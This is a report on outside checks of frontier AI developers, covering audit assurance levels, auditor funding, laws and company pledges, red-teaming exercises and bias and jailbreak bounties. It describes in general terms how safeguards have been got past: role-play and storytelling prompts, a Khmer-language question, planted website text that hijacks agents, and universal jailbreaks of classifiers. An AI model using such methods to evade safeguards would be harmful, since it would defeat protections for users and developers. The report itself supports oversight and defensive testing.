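- The company changes the system after the audit, perhaps by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still carry it out in pieces.
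- The public product is secure but the model behind it is not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the product's safeguards.

Current evaluations are exposed to all four, because they mostly examine a single model at a single time.

Since auditors cannot check everything, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the dates are its forecasts from January 2026.

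| Level | Access | Length | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across the company | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
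| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant processes, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all computing infrastructure, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

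At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. It would typically conclude something like "three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks." The auditor could find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between the company's policy and its documents. It could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a training run that the company never mentioned.

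An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. The audit team tries to reproduce some of the company's own test results and reads decision records to check whether managers followed the release procedure. It also compares the statistical behaviour of the model it was given with that of the model customers use, to confirm that they are the same. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud, because the auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not trying to deceive them.

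AAL-3 auditors may look at any system, process or decision. They could rule out secret training runs above an agreed size by accounting for the company's computing power. They would also review major decisions as the company made them. They would detect most concealment, but would have to trust that their monitoring equipment worked and that at least one auditor was honest.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company is cheating and has ample resources to do it. Its methods resemble those used to verify arms-control treaties. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues think an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might eventually need this level. They say AAL-4 is infeasible today and AAL-3 is very difficult at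 best.

They place the best current practice at AAL-1, and one of their examples is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The paper is not quite consistent about whether audits already exist. It counts METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits, but also states that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, does not yet exist. It also concedes that some other industries would not call AAL-1 work an audit. The stricter usage seems better, because an assessment that rests largely on a company's own statements cannot do much to verify them. By that standard, no developer had been audited by the start of 2026, though a few had gone through thorough outside reviews.

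Calling a check an "audit" matters because people may trust it more than they should. Critics use the term "audit washing", by analogy with ethics washing, for a company commissioning a shallow check and then using the auditor's name to deflect harder questions. Financial auditors call a milder version of this problem the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors claim far less.

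The assurance levels are partly meant to address this, since auditors issuing an AAL-1 report would have to state what they had taken on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the system changes. And they want a body that can supervise auditors and revoke their accreditation, like the board the United States set up to oversee company auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Supervision is probably the most important of these proposals. New York's employers published their audits with figures and dates, and the city's reviewers still missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller found.

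### Who would pay, and AVERI's role

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please it. Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after accounting frauds, both had outside auditors. AI evaluators face the same risk, and they also depend on developers for access. Even an evaluator that takes no money may hesitate to publish something that would stop the developer from inviting it back.

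Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also suggest standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. This would remove the most direct pressure on auditors at the top two levels, but nobody can yet perform audits at those levels. Developers could still pay their auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2.

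Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund, which could start sooner. Frontier developers would pay into it, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first money. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish one evaluator. But the industry could still favour lenient evaluators unless someone outside it decided how to spend the money.

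The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has taken up these questions most directly. It is a non-profit co-founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of both the 2020 report and *Frontier AI Auditing*, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years. AVERI launched on 15 January 2026, having raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years' work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing.

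In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank that will develop standards and tools, argue for policies that encourage auditing, and run a few pilot audits to show how the work can be done. He expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to carry out most audits. The 2020 report recommended a task force with a similar job, researching how to conduct and fund audits. AVERI is a single institute rather than a coalition, but *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from more than two dozen organisations. The recommendation has largely been met, nearly six years later.

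AVERI has its own conflicts of interest. Its donors include several current and former employees of frontier developers and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and stands to gain if audits become normal. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. Brundage says that no donor provides most of the money. Some of his co-authors on the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which might win business or influence from the system the paper recommends. These ties are a reason to have someone else check the paper's cost estimates and timetables, though they don't refute its arguments.

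The first standard to come out of this work is AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that AVERI helped to found. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, their access and the openness of their reporting. Brundage, whose staff helped to write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that settles practical questions such as when a developer should show auditors its training process and whether auditors should use company-issued laptops. AEF-1 is voluntary, and for now its main use may be to give evaluators a published minimum to cite when a developer offers them less.

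Brundage told Kahn that commercial pressure might persuade developers to accept audits before the law requires them. Large customers could demand audits before buying AI systems, insurers could make them a condition of cover, and investors could insist on them before investing very large sums. If a publicly traded developer had skipped audits and something went wrong, its shareholders might sue. These predictions are reasonable, but Brundage has a stake in them.

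### What developers must do, and what they have promised

European law comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not explicitly call for audits of how they do so. The details are in a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test such models and to give the evaluators free access.

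The code exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. And the evaluators test models, whereas an audit as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define it would also cover the company's security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions.

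Two California bills would promote auditing without requiring it. As introduced, SB 813, a version of the regulatory market, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to be certified would gain some protection in court if their systems hurt someone. Much depends on how hard the certificate is to get, because a lenient certifier would give developers unearned legal protection as well as good publicity. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. This might have helped in New York, where the law left people arguing over who counted as an independent auditor.

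In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can see what short visits would miss, such as how a system changes after its release and which models the staff use before the public hears of them. That might bring an assessment up to AAL-2, or towards AAL-3 if the evaluators could look wherever they wished. But evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share their views. The value of the pledge therefore depends on its terms, particularly whether the company can choose or remove the evaluators and whether they can publish findings it dislikes.

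The second promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It includes Google, Meta and xAI, which the embedded-evaluator pledge does not. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though a signatory that hired an undemanding auditor, or none, would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

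Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Unlike New York's approach, it places the duty on the companies that build the models and hold the evidence. How much outsiders learn from the audits will depend on how much auditors can examine beyond what the developer chooses to show them, and on whether state officials read the reports more carefully than New York City's officials did.

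## How did red teaming become standard practice, and what does it prove?

Red teaming requires much less of a developer than an audit does, because a company can attack its own AI system without showing outsiders its files. The method is also much older than modern AI. The American military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled how the Soviet Union might behave (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists later adopted the idea.

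In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed that every organisation developing AI should run red teaming exercises on its own systems. They also proposed that red teamers from different organisations should form a professional community, but they left this idea out of their formal recommendation and presented it only as an experiment worth trying.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" predicted that a red-teaming community would notice kinds of attack that recur across companies. Small developers could share the cost of a team that none could afford alone, and members could publish methods and study cases together. The precedent was ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used against computer systems.

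Trade secrets were the main obstacle to sharing red teaming lessons. Makers of driverless cars, for example, could learn a lot from each other's failures, but they are close competitors. Brundage and colleagues also warned that if all red teamers learned the same methods, they might share the same blind spots and give developers a false sense of security. In 2021, Avin and colleagues wrote that exchange between organisations was still uncommon. They suggested that an independent third party could run exercises, partly because competitors that cooperate directly may break antitrust law.

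### The steps of an exercise

Suppose the translation company from the earlier example wants to know whether strangers can extract other users' documents from its service. It first needs a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A curious customer with an ordinary account poses a different threat from a thief with an employee's password. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, summarizes this step as the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

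The company then chooses its testers, who may be experts, members of the public or other AI models. The choice affects what they find. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

Next, the company decides which version of the system to give them. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options:

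| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restricts it | It is hard to use and unlike the eventual product |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | Other protections are still missing |
| Unreleased system with its main safeguards | Whether filters and other protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the released product |
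| Released product | How the whole system resists attack | The public is already using it |

The testers then probe the system and record each input and output, the type of harm and how serious they think it is. Testers with open-ended instructions can find problems nobody expected, but they may spend their time on ones that matter little in practice. Narrow instructions make them more likely to miss unexpected problems.

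Someone must then decide which outputs count as failures. If no company policy covers a case, the company has to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. It can fix a failure by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting a feature. Testers found that indirect descriptions could get sexual images past DALL-E's safeguards, so OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

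Finally, the company tests the system again. OpenAI often turns its testers' inputs into automated tests that it can repeat with little effort. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts based on the ones red teamers wrote, then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote them. A good result shows that the company has dealt with those attacks and similar ones, but an attacker may try something else.

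### How the practice spread

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the first detailed accounts of a large red-teaming exercise. Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, and released their 38,961 attacks as a dataset for other researchers. The workers did not know which model they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with four versions of each size.

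One version had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to give answers that people found helpful and harmless. These models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other versions showed no clear trend. But the evidence for this trend came from an automated judge of harmfulness, and Anthropic had trained these models to score well with the same kind of judge. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. The evidence that larger models of this kind were safer is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

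The exercise also had large gaps. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. They earned more by working faster, and some reused a template with a few words changed. Nobody tried to obtain malicious computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.

In July 2023, seven leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models. A public exercise followed in August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google,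 Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Participants often got what they wanted by asking a model to tell a story or play a role. They could also get the model to agree with a false claim by stating it with authority, so an ordinary user might mislead a chatbot by accident.

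ITPro Today reported that 76% of the submissions meant to show faulty mathematics succeeded, as did 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. These figures don't measure how often chatbots make such mistakes in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause them and chose which attempts to submit. The organisers also couldn't rank the companies fairly. The dataset didn't identify the vendor behind each conversation, and some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

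That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times and required federal agencies to write guidelines for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then large developers routinely used red teaming when preparing releases. OpenAI had used outside testers for its major models since DALL-E 2 in 2022 and had set up a standing network of experts.

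### People and automated attackers

Microsoft's red teamers had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They try to imitate real attacks on a whole product, because it may have other weaknesses even if its model does well in a laboratory test.

The time allowed for testing varies widely. Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied ran for six or seven months before release, while Apollo Research had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. Developers usually summarise the results in a system card, a document published with a new model, and they decide how much to include. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced its decisions.

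Much of the routine work is now automated, at least in research. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks. In 20, people did the testing by hand. In another 42, they also used AI, often to write test inputs or find errors in the outputs. Another 14 used algorithms that kept altering an input until something went wrong.

Computers often do the scoring as well. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 39 used a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. Thirty-five used language models as judges, and only 13 had people label outputs. Some papers used more than one method.

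Automated red teaming is inexpensive and can run continuously, but someone has to specify what it should look for. Ahmad and colleagues still valued human testers for exploring new abilities that had no reliable tests. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues also expected human testing to become harder, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more expertise.

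Large red-teaming exercises with human participants continue. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by making them follow an attacker's instructions. Participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of 13 frontier models, according to NIST, the centre's parent agency. None of the models was therefore immune, but this result does not show how often an attack would succeed against any one of them.

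Participants in a government-run exercise in Singapore found a weakness that English-speaking testers would probably have missed. In one comparison, they needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get protected information out of a system in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, suggests in *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) that the model may have had too little Khmer training data to recognise what the question was really asking for.

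### How much of the shared community exists

Developers now share more than they did in 2020. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum soon published accounts of its members' red teaming but acknowledged "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". In 2025, its members agreed to share information with each other about threats and vulnerabilities. This may help them prepare for attacks that a competitor has already seen, but it does little for customers or small developers outside the group.

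MITRE's ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK, is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It comes closest to the precedent that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Red teamers can use it to decide what to try, but it doesn't show customers how well a particular product resists those attacks.

Governments have contributed tools and organised joint work. The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models, which all participants used in the 2024 exercise at DEF CON. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this event as less flashy than the 2023 one and more concerned with procedure. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people tested a single open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel that included the institute's safety staff decided whether their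 findings called for changes to the model's documentation. Successful participants received cash, as in a bounty programme. Testing only one model avoided the previous year's problem of comparing unlike systems.

There is still no common standard for what a red-teaming exercise should cover or what a developer should report. Ganguli and colleagues asked for shared norms in 2022, noting that companies have strong reasons to withhold embarrassing findings. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no standard way of reporting results. When NIST asked for public comments, even companies experienced in red teaming wanted more concrete guidance. The community that Brundage and colleagues imagined therefore exists mainly as shared tools, catalogues and occasional events. Companies share much less about how their own systems performed, and small developers still have no regular way to split the cost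 of a first-rate team.

### What a failed attack proves

Red teaming is much better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. If the translation company says that no customer can obtain another's documents, one successful attack disproves the claim, but a hundred failed attacks show only that those attempts did not work.

A red team can make many attempts and still miss a flaw that shows up in public use. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts. A red team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the public then makes a million similar attempts, about 100 will succeed. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they can learn from each other.

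Comparing results between exercises is harder still. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, but judges disagree about what success is. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks on Anthropic's models and found only "poor to fair agreement" on which had worked.

Wan and colleagues tested the problem by giving eight automated judges the same responses, collected from two older Meta models under the same method of attack. Wan also labelled every response by hand.

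| Judge | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher using the HarmBench classifier might conclude that Llama-3 was the safer model, while one using OpenAI's moderation tool might conclude the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews that human labelers had marked as successes. OpenAI's tool flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or weapons.

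The success rate also depended on which ratings counted as success. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

These results come from English prompts, two old models and one person's labels, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The judges agreed on most responses, and by all eight judges' scores, a second method of attack worked far better than the first. Large differences may therefore show up whichever judge is used. But when a developer announces that a new model is a few percentage points harder to attack than a competitor's, readers need to know who or what scored the responses, and by what rule.

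Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. All six exercises they studied revealed harmful or risky behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often disclosed too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell whether the problems had been solved. Internal teams may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, and outside testers usually have no power to block it.

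The six cases are not conclusive, because Feffer and colleagues could study only what companies had disclosed, and a developer that fixes a flaw may not need to cancel a release. Safety concerns can also now delay a model, as they did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Still, the criticism applies whenever a company announces that it has red-teamed a system but says little about what it found.

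Defenders of red teaming reply that it was never meant to certify that a system is safe. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit" and warned that people may reveal fewer weaknesses if they think they are being audited. On this view, a red team that finds serious flaws has done its job. Feffer and colleagues agree that the exercises they studied exposed problems that more systematic tests had missed.

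This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to improve products, but it does not justify citing an exercise as proof of safety. It also leaves open whether developers are looking for problems in the right places. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current work for concentrating on technical flaws in models and treats red teaming as only a small part of the tools needed for AI safety and security.

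Brundage and colleagues proposed red teaming, but they thought a red team could make a developer's safety claims more credible only to the extent that its methods were effective and it could show that it used them. To meet that condition, a developer would have to publish its threat model, the testers' time and access, the scoring rule and the results of the retest. Feffer and colleagues also wanted the developer to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, went further and called for outsiders to set the thresholds, so that a developer could not look at its results first and then decide they were good enough.

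## Do developers pay outsiders to find bias and safety flaws?

A developer that organises a red-teaming exercise usually chooses the testers. With a bounty, it can instead publicly describe the flaws it wants found and pay whoever finds them. At the time Brundage and colleagues proposed bounties for bias and safety flaws, people who found such flaws often complained on social media or went to the press.

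OpenAI's security bounty, run through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, follows the software industry's usual pattern. The company defines which products people may test and which kinds of flaw count. Finders report flaws privately, and the company confirms them, rates their severity and pays accordingly. OpenAI at first offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000, which it raised to $100,000 in March 2025. It promises to repair confirmed flaws promptly. Finders must keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. The company offers "safe harbour", or protection, to researchers who follow its rules. Fortune (2023) reported that most rewards were between $200 and $300 soon after the programme opened in April 2023.

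### Why AI flaws are harder to reward

Suppose a customer of the translation company finds that changing one digit in a web address opens a stranger's document. The company can confirm this in minutes, and an engineer can fix it.

Another customer notices that the system calls doctors "he" and nurses "she" when the original language does not indicate their sex. One translation proves little, because the system had to choose some pronoun. The customer would have to test many sentences, and the company would have to decide what a fair result is. It might want "she" half the time, or as often as women do the job. There may also be no line of code to correct, and retraining the model could make its other translations worse.

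Some flaws are also hard to reproduce. If a model gives a dangerous answer only once in 200 attempts, an engineer who tries to confirm the report may never see it.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding model safety from its security bounty. It said safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form and did not pay for those reports.

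Brundage and colleagues had foreseen much of this. They said that anyone setting up an AI bounty would need to decide how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions, how people would report problems in a product already in use, when to disclose those problems and how to handle fixes. They also warned that a badly specified bounty might create perverse incentives, drawing talented people into work of little value. They thought a developer might still pay to learn about a problem that had no available fix, so that it could warn users.

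Bounties for finding flaws do not help people who lack the means to investigate. Brundage and colleagues noted that it took considerable analysis and resources to discover racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Developers offering a bounty for that kind of flaw would also need to provide access to data.

### Twitter's contest

Twitter provided such access in 2021. It had been cropping photographs in people's feeds with a model that predicted how likely each part of a picture was to catch the eye, known as its "saliency" score. Twitter cropped the picture around the part with the highest score. In autumn 2020, users complained that the model favoured white faces over black ones. Twitter tested the model and confirmed that it treated groups unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing most photographs uncropped on phones.

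Twitter then invited outsiders to look for harms it had missed. It released the model and the cropping code, and anyone with an account on HackerOne, another bounty platform, could enter the contest between 30 July and 6 August (Twitter, 2021). Tech Brew (2021) reported that Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams led the project.

Scoring was the hardest part of the challenge to design, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The rules had to be concrete enough for judges to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody at the company had thought of. Judges gave different points for different types of harm, and considered both each entrant's code and their explanation of why the harm mattered.

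Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won first prize. He altered some features of computer-generated faces, keeping the rest of each face much the same, and checked whether the saliency score rose. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that lightening the skin raised the score in 37% of cases, making the face more stereotypically feminine raised it in about a quarter, and making it look younger raised it in 18%. Slimmer faces also scored higher. These figures do not show how often the model cropped real people out of their photographs.

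Other winners showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures, favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and preferred emojis with lighter skin. Twitter concluded that the biases were embedded in the model and probably came from its training data, which recorded where people had looked in pictures. Before the contest, Twitter had committed to relying less on automatic cropping because it thought people were better placed to decide how to crop a picture.

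Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch reported in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that more than 30 individuals and teams entered the competition and five winners shared $7,000. A member of Twitter's ethics team said the company would have needed a year to find all the biases the entrants found. Kayser-Bril thought Twitter had got the work very cheaply, since most entrants received nothing. He contrasted the prizes with an average of over $10,000 for a security flaw, although early payments at OpenAI suggest many security researchers earn far less than that.

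He also objected that cropping was a relatively unimportant use of AI. Twitter had not let outsiders examine the algorithms that ranked posts or matched users with advertisements, where bias might have mattered more and exposing it might have done the company more harm.

Still, outsiders could check the results. Twitter invited the winners to present their work at the DEF CON hacker conference and, according to 9to5Mac, linked to the code for each winning entry. Other companies that used saliency models could therefore learn from the findings. Twitter announced the contest as a one-off.

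### Other bounties for bias

In January 2024, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened the first of two planned bias bounties to the public. Participants looked for biased answers from an open-source chatbot in situations relevant to the department's work. The department had not built the chatbot but might use such systems. The bounty could help it decide which systems to buy or how to use them, but could not require developers to fix anything.

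Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury co-founded after leaving Twitter, announced a series of ten bias bounties with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes. Contestants used data from the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON to build a model that would estimate whether a prompt was likely to make a chatbot produce factual errors, bias or misdirection. This may train people to assess AI systems, but the contestants were not reporting flaws to a company that had to fix them.

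The Algorithmic Justice League, an American organisation that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, had explored bounties for a broad range of harms to the public, including unfair bias, in a project that Avin and colleagues cited in 2021. The project's report, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), by Kenway, François and colleagues, considered how to redress harms as well as how to discover and disclose them. Redress matters because a bounty pays only the person who finds the flaw. Someone whom a biased system rejected for a job gets nothing, and may never learn that anyone found the bias.

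Companies have weaker reasons to pay outsiders to find bias and safety flaws than to find security flaws. Kayser-Bril pointed out that customers may choose a product because it is secure, and that firms have a reason to prevent data breaches because they must disclose them. The people harmed by algorithmic bias are often not paying customers, and the agencies that enforce discrimination law had little capacity to examine algorithms.

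### Bounties for jailbreaks

Among their rewards for safety flaws (as distinct from security flaws), Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the most for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Both companies want to know whether their models could help someone make weapons that cause mass casualties.

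In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical and biological weapons. Participants got access to an unreleased safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) said that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' outputs. This was true only of programmes open to everyone, because Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its public models.

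Anthropic later reported on a two-month bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that use a written set of rules to block harmful requests and answers. According to figures quoted in MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past them. Anthropic said nobody found a universal jailbreak.

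HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a further challenge that the two companies ran in February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that four participants cleared every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company had revised the filters since the earlier bounty, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, the second result is a reason not to treat an unclaimed prize as strong evidence that a model is secure. A single full award of $15,000 in the earlier bounty would have equaled about $5 for each hour the participants collectively spent, and a skilled attacker with a stronger motive might try much harder.

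That May, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for a test of another unreleased system, starting with people from the previous year's programme. It has since made the bounty continuous. By March 2026, Anthropic was also using it to test whether its monitoring detected attacks, and to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating publicly.

OpenAI began a similar programme for biology with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). It offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, to answer ten prohibited questions on biology and chemistry with a single prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 that August, but entrants also had to avoid triggering its moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five biology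 questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced these occasional rounds with a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward.

| Bounty | What was in scope | Who could enter | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Harms from one image-cropping model | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $3,500 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard | Invited researchers | $15,000 |
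| OpenAI biology, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5 | Vetted experts, by invitation or application | $25,000 |
| OpenAI safety, 2026 | Mainly harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company information and abuse of accounts | Public programme | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology, from July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of frontier models | Approved applicants | $50,000 |

These bounties are easier to score than Twitter's contest because the developer writes the prohibited questions in advance, and the model either answers them or does not. But participants look only for a danger the developer has already identified. Twitter's entrants could report harms the company had never considered.

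OpenAI has required participants in every biology round to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For the 2025 and April 2026 rounds, it said the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcements, but an obvious one is that making a working jailbreak public would be dangerous, and so might publishing the answers it produced. Vetting applicants also reduces the chance of giving someone dangerous a reason to practise jailbreaking. Anthropic started with invited researchers in 2024 because a small group would let it refine the process and respond to submissions quickly.

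Danger is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but a weaker reason to stop participants from saying, once a flaw is fixed, that somebody won. Under such broad agreements, customers learn how a safeguard performed only if OpenAI tells them. The bounty may make the product safer, but it gives outsiders little they can use to check OpenAI's claims about it.

### OpenAI's public safety bounty

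In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security flaws. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, OpenAI pays for text that an attacker could plant on a website to make someone's agent leak personal information, provided the attack works at least half the time.

That rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating reports they cannot reproduce, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker who tried it on 1,000 people's agents could expect to succeed about 100 times.

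OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for reports of abuse and safety risks, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Each report must recommend clear steps for dealing with the problem. OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but it may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. The program therefore mainly covers the safety problems that most resemble security bugs, and excludes many of the problems that had made OpenAI doubt whether bounties were suitable for safety.

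The listed categories do not include bias. A biased result might qualify under the exception, but the pronoun problem in the translation example probably would not, because it has no discrete fix. Anthropic's continuing programme is for universal jailbreaks. Developers piloted both bias and safety bounties, as the 2020 report recommended, but these two companies have standing bounties only for safety.

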